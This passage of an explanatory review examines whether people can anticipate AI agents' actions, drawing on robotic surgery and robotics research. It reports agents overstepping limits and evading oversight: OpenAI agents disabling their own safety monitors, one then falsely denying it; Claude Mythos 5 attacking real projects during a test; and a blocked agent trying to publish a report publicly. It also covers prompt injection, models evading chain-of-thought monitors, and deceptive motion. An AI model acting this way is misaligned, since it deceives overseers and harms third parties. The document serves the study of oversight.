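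Surgeons and staff have found ways to make up for what they can't see. A first assistant described keeping one eye on the robot and one on the screen while listening for changes in the pitch of the patient monitors, so he could alert the surgeon. The robot sounds a tone each time an instrument seals and cuts tissue, so everyone knows that cutting is under way. One surgeon, teaching from a separate console, burned a dotted line into the tissue to show a trainee where to cut. The dots showed her the whole route, much as a projected path does on a factory floor, but she still waited to hear him say "okay" before each cut.

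Other people do similar work less visibly. In *The Invisible Work of Robotic Surgery*, Vermeulen, Caldwell and colleagues (2026) studied the specialists that the vendor of the Mako surgical robot requires hospitals to have on hand. They argue that robotic surgery depends on coordination that people overlook when they treat it as a partnership between one surgeon and one machine.

### Saying "okay" out loud

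*What's going on there?* (Pelikan, 2018) used 68 hours of recordings to compare how surgeons ask for things in open and robotic surgery. In open surgery, a request usually takes two turns. For example, the surgeon asks for a clamp and the nurse hands it over, which also shows that the nurse heard and understood. In robotic surgery, a request usually takes three turns. The surgeon asks, someone answers aloud, and then someone does what was asked.

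The extra answer is necessary because the surgeon can't see anyone start to act. Without a reply, the surgeon doesn't know whether the team heard. If the team replies but nothing happens for a while, the surgeon can't tell whether there is a problem and has to stop and ask. Klein's theory of joint activity would predict this, since people who see less of the same scene have to work more deliberately to maintain common ground.

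Emergencies make coordination during robot-assisted surgery harder. In *Team members' reflections in debriefings after simulated robot-assisted surgery*, Krog, Spanager and colleagues (2025) analysed six discussions among 33 Danish doctors and nurses who had just dealt with, or in a few cases watched, a simulated massive bleed. To switch to open surgery, the surgeon must release the instruments, the team must remove the robot, and the surgeon must scrub in. An observer recalled that when one surgeon asked whether everyone agreed they would soon have to switch, nobody answered. An assistant nurse said he had been so caught up in his own task that he forgot to answer.

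The teams relied heavily on the assistant surgeon, who could look at the anaesthesiologist while talking and pass messages to the console. Both anaesthesiologists were reluctant to believe the surgeon's report that the bleeding had stopped, since blood might be collecting where the camera couldn't see it. Staff said that thinking ahead matters more in robotic surgery than in other kinds. But thinking ahead takes effort, and a chart of everyone's emergency tasks slowed less experienced members down even as it helped them, because they mentally went through everyone else's tasks before starting their own.

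Surgical teams seem to save time by anticipating requests. *Cognitive ergonomics and robotic surgery* summarises research in which teams fulfilled anticipated requests in 5 seconds and others in 26, and surgeons whose teams anticipated more reported a lower mental load. The time difference probably exaggerates the benefit, because the easiest requests to foresee are the routine ones, and the tools for those are likely to be within reach already.

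### How much does the distance matter?

People involved in robotic surgery are divided on whether it makes communication harder. *A national cross-sectional analysis of stakeholder views regarding the practice and governance* of robotic surgery surveyed 87 people, of whom 39.1% agreed that it does and 50.6% disagreed. But 61 of the 87 were robotic surgeons, who may not notice what people at the bedside are missing. Even so, 93.1% of respondents wanted communication training for the whole team.

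The shared screens may explain some of the disagreement. According to *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*, non-verbal interaction occurred 66% of the time between the surgeon and the assistant, who share the camera view, compared with 50% between the assistant and the scrub nurse, who are face to face. The surgeon and the assistant can apparently learn from the instruments on the screen much of what they used to learn from each other's hands and glances. The screen helps an anaesthetist little, because it shows the surgery but not what the surgeon is about to say or ask for.

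Poor communication is also associated with worse operations. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* describes a study in which each standard deviation of worse perceived communication was associated with 51 ml more blood loss and 31 more minutes of surgery. The study can't establish which caused which, since a difficult operation could easily make people communicate badly. *Team interactions in robotic-assisted surgery* (Nyein, Canady and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 54 studies and found that researchers used "communication" for anything from delays to personal ratings, which makes their results hard to combine.

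An open console might restore some of the lost cues. The Dexter robot has one, so the surgeon and the team can see each other. In interviews for *Challenges and opportunities in the implementation of a new robotic system*, surgeons and operating-room nurses saw this as a considerable advantage over the da Vinci, but anaesthesiologists noticed no difference. That may be because the green drape across the patient also separates them from the surgeon, whichever robot is used. Anaesthetic staff complained about this drape in Krog's debriefings.

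## Can people anticipate what an AI agent will do?

In robotic surgery, the bedside team can't see the surgeon's hands, so it relies on spoken requests and a shared screen. Someone who gives a job to an AI agent similarly relies on text, because the agent has no body to watch. People can usually follow the outline of what an agent intends. There is much less evidence that they can foresee its individual actions or mistakes, partly because most studies have measured trust or finished work rather than people's predictions of what the agent will do next.

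### What a person has to go on

A buyer at the gearbox factory might ask an agent to reorder bolts from the cheapest approved supplier. The agent may start with a plan preview, a list of its planned steps, such as checking the stock, comparing prices and placing the order. While it works, the buyer can read a running log of the pages it opens and the buttons it presses. Many agents also display some of their reasoning, the text a model writes before it answers or acts. The software may pause for approval before a risky step such as payment, and the buyer can interrupt at any point.

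*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that combines all of these. The agent's plan is a list of ordinary sentences that the user can edit, and the agent starts only after the user accepts it. The developers sort the agent's possible actions by whether they can be undone. Scrolling down a page never needs approval, while uploading a file always does. Clicking a button may or may not be reversible, so a separate language model decides whether to ask the user for approval.

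A plan short enough to read leaves out most of what the agent will do. A step called "Compare prices" might include opening an account with a new supplier. In Magentic-UI, one step can cover several actions, and the agent can change its approach within a step without showing the user a new plan. Mozannar and colleagues found that the agent often did more in a step than the description implied. A plan written as a computer program could be more exact, but most users would find it harder to understand.

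### Plans that look right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge such plans. In the study, 248 people oversaw an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could check and correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old, so its error rates are outdated, but the findings about how people read its plans may be less so.

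The table covers the 63 people who could not change anything. They read each plan and said whether they trusted it to produce the right result.

| Task | Researchers' rating of the plan (out of 5) | People who trusted the plan | Runs with the right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit-card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
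| Book return flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Trust hardly varied from task to task, while the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent performed only one action per step, so it left one out. A careful reader who knew that rule could have caught the mistake. The plan for the Japan trip was flawless, so reading it couldn't have revealed the problem. The agent went wrong later, when it usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

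He and colleagues count trust as well placed only if the plan itself was good, which slightly understates how well people judged the plans. The credit-card plan, for example, had flaws but usually worked, so the people who trusted it were mostly right about the result.

Letting people edit the plans had mixed effects. Of the 121 people who could, 104 changed at least one plan. Their changes raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%. But some people made correct plans worse. On the alarm task, 75% to 82% of runs succeeded when people could edit the plan, compared with 89% to 95% when they couldn't. Checking each action helped most with the Japan trip, where it raised the success rate from about 5% to more than 20%. Neither editing plans nor checking actions made people's trust more accurate, and editing made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating.

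### Planning together

The people who tried Magentic-UI were more positive about planning, though there were only 12 of them and the study had no comparison group. Each ran three jobs at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save money. They often edited the plan before the agent started, usually to add a preference, and several said the agent then followed the plan faithfully.

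Changing the plan partway through was less reliable, and some people complained that the agent ignored their changes. Many found the long record of its actions overwhelming. One participant noticed the agent looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website but decided to trust it anyway. Another was lenient with the plans because, as a first-time user, they didn't have a precise idea of how the system worked. People learned what the agent could do mainly by trial and error.

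Mozannar and colleagues also replaced the human with a second language model that had extra information about each task. This raised the share of tasks completed from 30.3% to 51.9%, although the agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks. Joint planning can't explain the whole increase, because the simulated user also supplied the final answer whenever the agent failed to give one, which happened in 18% of tasks. Both models were versions of GPT-4o from 2024, so these figures are also out of date.

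*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested joint planning with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Twenty-four people built or analysed spreadsheets, once with an agent that started work immediately and once with an agent that first asked questions and showed a plan.

| Average per person | With a plan | Without a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 10.4 min | 8.8 min |
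| Messages spent correcting the spreadsheet | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Requirements given in answer to the agent's questions | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Requirements added after reading the plan | 0.7 | – |
| Requirements added after seeing the agent's edits | 1.3 | 3.1 |

People preferred the planning version and had less to correct, but the finished spreadsheets were much the same. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the agent's questions. People made few changes after reading the plan, and only 10 of the 24 altered the first one they saw. The questions may have already settled everything important, or people may have skimmed the plan. The study can't show which, because it included no planted errors for people to find.

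Kumar and colleagues also faced a version of the cockpit's mode problem. In early trials, a single agent instructed to both plan and edit sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet when it was supposed to be planning. They split it into two agents and gave the planner no editing tools, so users could be sure the spreadsheet wouldn't change during planning, even if the model didn't follow its instructions. Editing starts only when the user presses a button.

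None of these studies tested prediction directly. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), which describes more ways for people to revise a plan, also compares tools on efficiency, effort and success. Sarter and Woods learned more about pilots by pausing during a task to ask them what the aircraft would do next. An experimenter could test people's predictions of an agent in the same way by pausing it halfway, showing them its plan and log, and comparing their forecasts with its next ten actions. Roboticists have also built planners that choose early steps because they make the later ones easier to predict.

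### Approving and interrupting

The largest body of data on how people supervise agents comes from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It originally required the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" this caused, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

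Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests to run commands but rejected 39% of its plans. The 97% alone proves little, because most commands are safe and deserve approval. The gap may arise partly because people see a plan once, in ordinary language, while thinking about the whole job, whereas requests to run commands interrupt other work, perhaps dozens of times a day. People may also reject a plan because seeing it changes their mind about what they want, so the 39% doesn't show how many faults they found.

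An experiment gives better evidence of inattention. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and, partway through a coding session, replaced the text of one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces these requests. But a worker who has approved 50 harmless actions could easily miss a harmful one, for the same reason that pilots stop listening to an alarm that is usually false.

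The replacement, auto mode, uses another model to check each action and block the risky ones. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands and let 116 through. In August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

Auto mode probably protects people better than approving actions themselves did, and like a safety scanner around a robot arm, it doesn't require anyone to predict what the machine will do. But people no longer see most actions before they happen. When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for another way to do the job, which may not be the way the person had in mind. In an incident inside Anthropic, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode stopped it.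 Someone who had approved a plan to upload the report would be unlikely to expect the agent to try publishing it.

What an agent reads during a task can also change what it does. When Mozannar and colleagues switched off Magentic-UI's protections, text planted on a web page could get it to search for private security keys, or to log in to its own control page and approve its own actions. With the protections on, none of their 24 attack scenarios worked. Newer agents resist such attacks better. In a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode.

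The other way to supervise an agent is to let it run and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic studied this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), before auto mode became the default. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

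Experienced users may have learned when the agent is likely to go wrong and be saving their attention for those moments. They may equally be giving it harder jobs. The study also notes that manual approval was the default, so some of the change may reflect users adjusting the product to their taste. Showing that experienced users predict the agent better would require checking whether their interruptions came before real mistakes. Half of all turns also ended within about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to read a log and object.

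### From past answers to new ones

People also predict how well an AI system will do from what it has got right or wrong before. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalization function. They collected 19,000 examples of how people changed their beliefs about whether a model would answer one question correctly after seeing its answer to another. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models.

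People generalised consistently enough that software could predict how they would do it, but the models' actual strengths didn't follow the same pattern. Someone who sees a model solve a hard physics problem may reasonably expect it to manage simple arithmetic, because a person who could solve the problem could also do the arithmetic.

A better model can be worse to rely on if people trust it with too many questions. Suppose people trust a weak model with only 20 of 100 questions, and it gets 19 right. They trust a stronger model with 80, and it gets 72 right. If each right answer earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 10, the weak model scores 9 and the stronger one scores −8. Vafa and colleagues found that when mistakes carried a large penalty, more capable models such as GPT-4 sometimes did worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them.

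GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models make far fewer elementary mistakes. That may shrink the problem, or it may lead people to give models harder jobs because they did easier ones well. The study also looked at single answers, whereas an agent's user has to generalise from finished jobs to new ones in which the agent may take dozens of actions.

What people learn about a system can also stop being true when its maker updates it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) studied this with a simple labelling game. Online workers received advice from an AI called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time at first. They could accept the advice or pay a small cost to get the correct label. Workers more easily learned when to distrust Marvin if its errors followed a simple rule without exceptions.

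Suppose Marvin mislabels every red square, and red squares make up 20 of 100 objects. A worker who has noticed this pays for those 20 labels, accepts the other 80, and makes no mistakes. An update then corrects Marvin's errors on red squares but causes it to mislabel 10 blue circles. Its accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%, but a worker with the same habits now makes 10 mistakes. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, updates that preserved what workers had learned improved the team's performance, while incompatible updates hurt it even though the AI had become more accurate.

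One proposed method for training an updated AI system penalises new errors on cases the old version got right, which somewhat reduces overall accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) fitted this method to individual users and improved the trade-off between avoiding such errors and overall accuracy by about 20% on average, and by up to 300% for certain users.

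Both studies used systems much simpler than today's agents, and a worker in the labelling game could learn Marvin's weakness in an afternoon. An agent's weaknesses are harder to list, so its users probably know them less well. An update can still remove something users rely on, as OpenAI found when it tested how much its newest model's reasoning revealed.

### Does the written reasoning show what is coming?

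A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, would be a very good basis for predicting its next action if it always included the considerations behind that action, but a model can do part of the work without writing it down. Researchers therefore measure monitorability, which is roughly how often a reader of the reasoning, normally another AI model, can tell that the model is misbehaving.

*Astra is hard to monitor* describes how OpenAI tested how well a monitor could catch misbehaviour by its GPT-6 Astra model. In one version, the monitor saw only the model's inputs and reasoning. OpenAI scored the monitor on recall, the share of actual misbehaviour it caught. It ran the tests both under ordinary conditions and with the model under pressure to evade the monitor.

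Astra's reasoning revealed less than that of earlier models. It was often shorter, and more often empty or nearly empty. The Stack quotes OpenAI as saying that it could "omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs". OpenAI was confident that changes to the model's architecture hadn't caused the decline, which coincided with Astra's greater ability to do tasks without reasoning in words first.

In its September 2026 safety overview of Astra, OpenAI concluded that the model could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence came from tests in which researchers had told the model to try. The researchers saw no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and thought the risk might largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra was also less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

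The newer model misbehaved less, but its reasoning was harder to monitor. People could face more surprises or fewer, depending on the size of each change. As an invented example, suppose an older model breaks a rule in 20 of 10,000 runs and the monitor catches 90% of these, so 2 go undetected. If a newer model breaks a rule in 10 of 10,000 runs and the monitor catches 60%, 4 go undetected. Someone who had learned to rely on the reasoning could therefore be surprised more often, even though the model misbehaves less.

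Detailed, fluent reasoning that is wrong about the situation could mislead a reader more than short reasoning, which at least looks uninformative. Investigators found such reasoning in a 2026 incident.

### Two accounts from October 2026

On 20 October, OpenAI described two of its agents that had weakened safety monitoring during routine coding jobs, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). One agent, which was repairing a testing system and had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off security alerts. The other removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it hadn't.

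In both cases the person had asked for something ordinary. The first agent's action makes some sense if it treated alerts as a kind of message, but to prevent it, the programmer would have had to think of that reading beforehand. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. It couldn't tell whether the agents had followed instructions too zealously or had a tendency to avoid being monitored. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because clearer instructions should improve the behavior of an overzealous agent but might not change one that avoids monitoring.

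ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also reports the false denial, which shows that an agent's account of its own work can be untrue. Asking the agent what it has done is the easiest way to catch up on a long job, and several people in the Magentic-UI study relied on the agent's own summaries. A log kept by another program is slower to read, but the agent's account can't alter it.

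The other case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted against real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

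Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people in the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when the researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

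Anyone who had questioned the model beforehand would have got a sensible answer and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The model had given a judgement about harm, not a prediction of its own conduct. But people ordinarily treat such a judgement as a guide to conduct, since a colleague who says that something would hurt people is unlikely to do it. Reading the model's reasoning as it appeared would have helped more, because it openly discussed the targets. Even then, a reader who accepted that the targets were simulated might have let the attack go ahead. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications of this kind could make monitoring harder.

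Anthropic found something similar when it reviewed other security incidents. It reported that its models pursued their tasks recklessly and showed "biased reasoning", disregarding or misreading evidence that they were on the real internet. The case that worried Anthropic most also involved Mythos 5, which made extensive efforts to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software.

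AISI's test conditions were unusual because it had given the models internet access and disabled some safety filters to find out what they were capable of, according to its *Incident Report*. Internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests. The 9 runs in 43 therefore don't show how often an office agent would do such a thing. The mismatch between the model's answers and its actions is more likely to matter in ordinary work, because people question agents there too.

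Agents' behavior is harder to anticipate on long jobs. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so an agent that respected a limit in the first hour might no longer follow it by the fifth. Training the models specifically to remember instructions helped them stay within their limits for longer. OpenAI also built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions, because a series of steps can get around a restriction even when each step looks harmless.

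## Which lessons from robots carry over to AI agents, and which do not?

Advice from robotics and aviation about what to tell people carries over fairly well to AI agents, but advice that depends on watching the machine mostly doesn't, because an agent has no body, acts quickly and can pursue a goal in ways nobody has listed. Limited permissions can replace some of what a robot's body provides, but only if the agent can't change them.

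Findings may not carry over even from one study of human-AI teams to another. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 papers on such teams by features such as who leads and how long the team lasts. They found five types of team and questioned whether results from one type apply to the others. The table therefore lists each lesson from robots with the condition that made it work.

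| Lesson | Condition it depends on | Do AI agents meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people what affects their next decision | The designer knows what that decision is | Often |
| State the intention in words when there are many possible goals | The words match the plan the machine carries out | Partly |
| Announce changes of mode or authority | The modes are distinct | Only if separate software enforces them |
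| Keep behaviour stable | People have had time to learn it | Yes, until an update |
| Test people's predictions | The tester can pause the work | Yes |
| Keep a safeguard that needs no prediction | The machine can't switch it off | Only if it is out of the agent's reach |
| Infer the goal from early movement | There are few goals, and physics limits the movement | No |
| Watch, and step in if necessary | The action is slow enough to follow | Rarely |
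| Stop the machine when in doubt | Stopping leaves things safe | Sometimes |
| Let the coworker direct the machine | One person works beside one machine | Often not |
| Take the machine's signals at face value | Nothing rewards misleading signals | Not reliably |

### Telling people what they need to know

In the hallway experiments by Goyal and colleagues, people walked more smoothly when the robot showed which side it would pass on than when it showed its destination. A buyer whose AI agent reorders bolts makes a different decision, usually whether to approve the order, correct it or leave it alone. The buyer needs to know that the cheapest supplier can't deliver until March, or that the deadline to cancel is five o'clock, but not which pages the agent opened.

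An agent that reports everything can harm people's work. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Google that took part in team chats, documents and bug reports. More than 20 teams used it over five months, and the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of them. The agent treated differences between versions of a document as errors, and one morning several developers had to stop work to deal with its comments. It also tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. The researchers deliberately picked people with good and bad opinions of the agent, so the interviews can't show how common such failures were.

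This lesson is hard to apply to an agent because it does many kinds of job, and its designer can't foresee every decision a user will face. But a short list probably covers most of the important ones. The software could always notify the user before the agent spends money, deletes something or contacts an outsider, and whenever the agent skips a step.

Words also suit an agent because its possible actions are so varied. In Cohen's study, viewers predicted a robot's next action correctly twice as often from text as from its posture. But a robot's text can come straight from its controller, while an agent's plan preview is written by a model that may later depart from it. In the study by He and colleagues, even a flawless plan for a trip to Japan usually led to the wrong itinerary.

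Ordinary software could make the preview more reliable by displaying the item, quantity, price and supplier just before the order goes out. The software reads these details from the command, so the model can't misdescribe them. They cover only the next action, so the buyer still needs the plan to see further ahead.

### Modes, updates and tests

The Asiana crew didn't notice that their automatic throttle had stopped controlling speed. People who use agents need to know when an agent makes a similar change, such as moving from drafting orders to placing them. Kumar and colleagues gave their planning agent no editing tools, which made the change from planning to editing unmistakable.

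Small symbols are a risk with AI agents, as they were in the A320's cockpit. People at Google use emoji reactions in chat to show that they have seen a message or dealt with a problem. One person Qadri and colleagues interviewed complained that coworkers had to work out what the agent's own reactions meant.

Interviewees also wanted the agent to earn its independence gradually, and the researchers recommend introducing its ability to act unprompted in stages. The bolt-buying agent might start by drafting orders, then place small ones, and later choose suppliers. Each stage would need to be announced, since a colleague who thinks the agent only drafts orders may leave a half-finished request where the agent can act on it. A good record at one stage is also limited evidence about the next, because an agent that drafts orders well under review may act differently when nobody checks its work.

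Stability matters because people learn how a machine behaves. Bansal and colleagues found that an update could make a team perform worse even while making the AI more accurate. In an online discussion among researchers (McCarthy, 2023, *Tools or Teammates?*), Stephen Gilbert raised the same problem with voice assistants, whose users have to revise their mental models after an update. A factory usually decides when to reprogram its robot arm, whereas an agent's maker may replace the underlying model for all users at once.

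The maker of an AI agent has to update it to fix faults and security holes, but could keep the behaviors people rely on most, such as when the agent asks for approval and what it does after a refusal. The maker could also run the old and new versions on the same past jobs and tell users where the two versions act differently.

It is easier to test whether people can predict an agent than an aircraft, because an experimenter can copy the agent's state halfway through a job and run it from that point many times. Suppose a buyer thinks there is an 80% chance that a purchasing agent will ask before opening an account with a new supplier. If it asks in 9 of 20 runs, the buyer's estimate is 35 percentage points too high. The test needs simulated suppliers, because real ones can't be reset between runs.

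Existing tests mostly examine the agent's reasoning text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes using a language model to rate the text's "legibility" and "coverage", roughly how easy it is to follow and how much of the necessary reasoning it includes. In robotics, legibility instead refers to how well an observer can infer the right goal. Someone could follow every sentence of an agent's reasoning and still wrongly predict its next action.

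### What can stand in for a robot's body?

A watcher can infer which of two boxes a robot arm is reaching for because the formula has only two goals to compare. The person overseeing an AI agent usually knows its goal, having set it, but not how the agent will pursue it. Predicting the agent's actions from that goal is therefore often harder than inferring the goal from its actions. When the Anthropic agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public site. Its goal was still to deliver the report, so asking it to restate that goal wouldn't have helped much.

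Physics also helps people predict a robot. An arm moving at 1 m/s can't travel more than half a metre in the next half second. Nothing comparable limits an agent, which can read a stock list and then email every supplier in the country.

Permissions can limit an AI agent much as physical constraints limit a robot. An agent without email access can't send email, whatever it plans to do. A sandbox goes further by isolating the agent in a computing environment where it can run programs and change files without affecting anything outside. Like the protective separation distance between a robot and a worker, a sandbox limits harm without requiring anyone to predict what the machine will do.

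This is probably the most useful lesson from factory safety, but sandboxes have weaknesses that a scanner beside a robot arm doesn't. Useful agents need some access to the world outside the sandbox, and any such access lets some harm through, as AISI found when it gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking test. The agent also has to be unable to weaken the safeguard. The Fraunhofer researchers kept the certified scanner independent of their new camera, but two OpenAI agents weakened their own safety monitoring during routine coding jobs.

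Permissions are also a crude substitute for judgement. The Google agent had its own account, and teams could give it the same access as a human colleague. It once posted a link to an unfinished poster that someone had stored in the team folder but didn't want others to see yet. Qadri and colleagues recommend permissions designed for agents, which might let an agent read a file without sharing it.

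Tighter limits on an AI agent have drawbacks, as does a larger safety zone around a robot. The Google developers stopped the agent from using private conversations in group chats, and some people then found it less helpful because it couldn't act on what they had told it privately. Others moved sensitive discussions about hiring to places the agent couldn't see.

Speed is another problem, since an agent like Claude Code often finishes before anyone could object. But software can wait in a way that a falling object can't. The agent could put each order in a queue for long enough that someone can catch a mistake:

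holding time ≥ time to notice + time to decide + time to cancel

If the buyer checks the queue every 20 minutes, needs 5 minutes to judge an order and 1 minute to cancel it, each order has to stay in the queue for at least 26 minutes. At 30 orders an hour, about 13 would be waiting at any moment. The buyer would soon stop reading them carefully, just as most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. Holding only unusual or irreversible orders makes more sense.

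Stopping an agent in the middle of a job can leave things in a bad state. If it stops after cancelling the old order for bolts but before placing the new one, the factory may run out. In this respect the agent is more like a walking humanoid, which can fall if its power is cut, than an arm fixed to a bench. It may need to finish or reverse a step before it stops.

One advantage agents have over humanoids is that software can often undo its work. It can restore a saved copy of a file, and a database can group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. These methods work well for files and records, but they don't bring back a payment or an email that someone has read.

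A stop control should also work regardless of how the model interprets it. One engineering lead at Google told the agent in a team channel to "stop talking", and the agent replied privately that it would prefer such feedback in private. Removing it from the chat or withdrawing its access to documents was a more dependable way to stop it.

### More than one person giving orders

Most of the robot experiments paired one person with one machine. The Google agent served whole teams, and one interviewee compared it to an intern taking instructions from nine people. A user who sees only some of the instructions colleagues have given an agent will find its behavior harder to predict, even if it follows all of them.

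Aviation offers a better model than the robot experiments for handling conflicting instructions. Since the Überlingen collision, international rules have specified which instruction pilots must follow when a controller contradicts their collision-avoidance system. A team could similarly decide who may change an agent's goal, who may only make suggestions, and whether anyone may stop it.

Giving each person a separate agent would avoid some of these conflicts, but the agents might make incompatible changes to the same document. Naming one owner is simpler, though colleagues still need a way to stop the agent when the owner is away.

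### Using the same formula to mislead

A robot that can calculate what a watcher will infer can also lead the watcher to the wrong inference. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, reversed the formula for legible motion so that the robot looks for the path ξ that minimises

∫ P(G<sub>actual</sub> | ξ<sub>S→ξ(t)</sub>) dt

This measure adds up, over the whole movement, the probability that the watcher assigns to the robot's actual goal. In the example with two boxes of screws, the arm could reach for the right-hand box by first swinging left to (−1.5, 2), where the formula gives the left-hand box a probability of 0.76. This deceptive path is 38% longer than the straight one, while an equally informative honest swing to the right adds only 11%.

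The researchers compared three kinds of deceptive movement in online tests. Exaggerating the movement towards the wrong object fooled people more than keeping the goal ambiguous or switching between the two objects. The researchers then had 12 people play a game against a real robot. Each player had to work out which of two bottles the robot would grab and take that bottle first. After two practice rounds with predictable motion, the robot deceived them. Their trust in it fell significantly, and they rated it a better opponent.

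Five of the 12 thought the deception was unintentional, and three of those attributed it to how the arm worked, saying for example that it had to stretch. The study was tiny and involved a game, but it suggests that people may excuse a misleading movement as a mechanical necessity. They might similarly excuse an agent's false report as a glitch.

In a repeated game, a robot that deceives too often becomes predictable. If it has two possible goals and signals the wrong one 80% of the time, a player who always assumes the opposite will be right 80% of the time. The robot's best strategy is to deceive half the time, because its signals then carry no information. An AI agent that misreports its work once in a hundred jobs is a more practical problem, because its user has good reason to believe its reports and will probably believe the false one too.

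Researchers have found the same symmetry in other kinds of planning. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* describes plans that hide a robot's goal by staying consistent with several goals at once, and the same underlying algorithm produces legible plans. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) uses one formulation for both motion that reveals a robot's goal and motion that conceals it when there are several observers. The worst motion in the tea-serving experiment deceived people by accident, and Dragan and colleagues point out that a robot can use the same mathematics to avoid doing so.

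Deception doesn't help a factory robot do its job, and engineers decide whether the formula that guides its movements rewards or penalises helping people correctly infer what it is doing. Nobody makes that choice as directly for an AI agent, because its habits come largely from training. If misleading people helps the agent earn rewards in training, it may learn to mislead them even if no engineer intended it.

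### Rewarding reasoning for how it looks

A developer who sees alarming statements in a model's reasoning might train the model to stop writing them. The statements might then disappear while the behaviour stays. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain that developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding only the final answer, not the reasoning. The reasoning can then include things that training would penalise in an answer, such as an intention to cheat. Citing work by Baker and colleagues, they warn that directly rewarding how the reasoning looks might make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions.

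The pressure can also be indirect. Training a model to give agreeable answers may change its reasoning, because the same parts of the model produce both. Showing the reasoning to users could push companies to make it look safe, so Korbak and colleagues don't recommend for or against it. This makes it harder to decide how to help people predict what agents will do. A sensible compromise might be to write plan previews for people and check them against the agent's actions, without scoring the reasoning itself.

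Some AI companies have accidentally scored their models' reasoning during training. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, reports that the programs scoring some recent OpenAI models could see the models' reasoning. OpenAI found no clear sign that this made the models harder to monitor, and the reviewer mostly agreed. According to the review, Anthropic also exposed reasoning to scoring in 8% of training episodes for three of its models. Redwood argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that such mistakes can make deliberate misbehaviour look unintentional, and that later models trained on the reasoning may inherit the problem.

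A limited amount of accidental scoring may do little measurable damage, but heavier pressure may not be safe. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues treat monitorability as something a change in training could weaken, and propose a broad set of tests to track it.

Training can also make reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) started with models that had become hard to monitor, some because of direct pressure from a monitor during training. A method that focuses on the least informative reasoning substantially restored their monitorability. It also improved monitors' predictions of safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks when applied to models that had not become hard to monitor.

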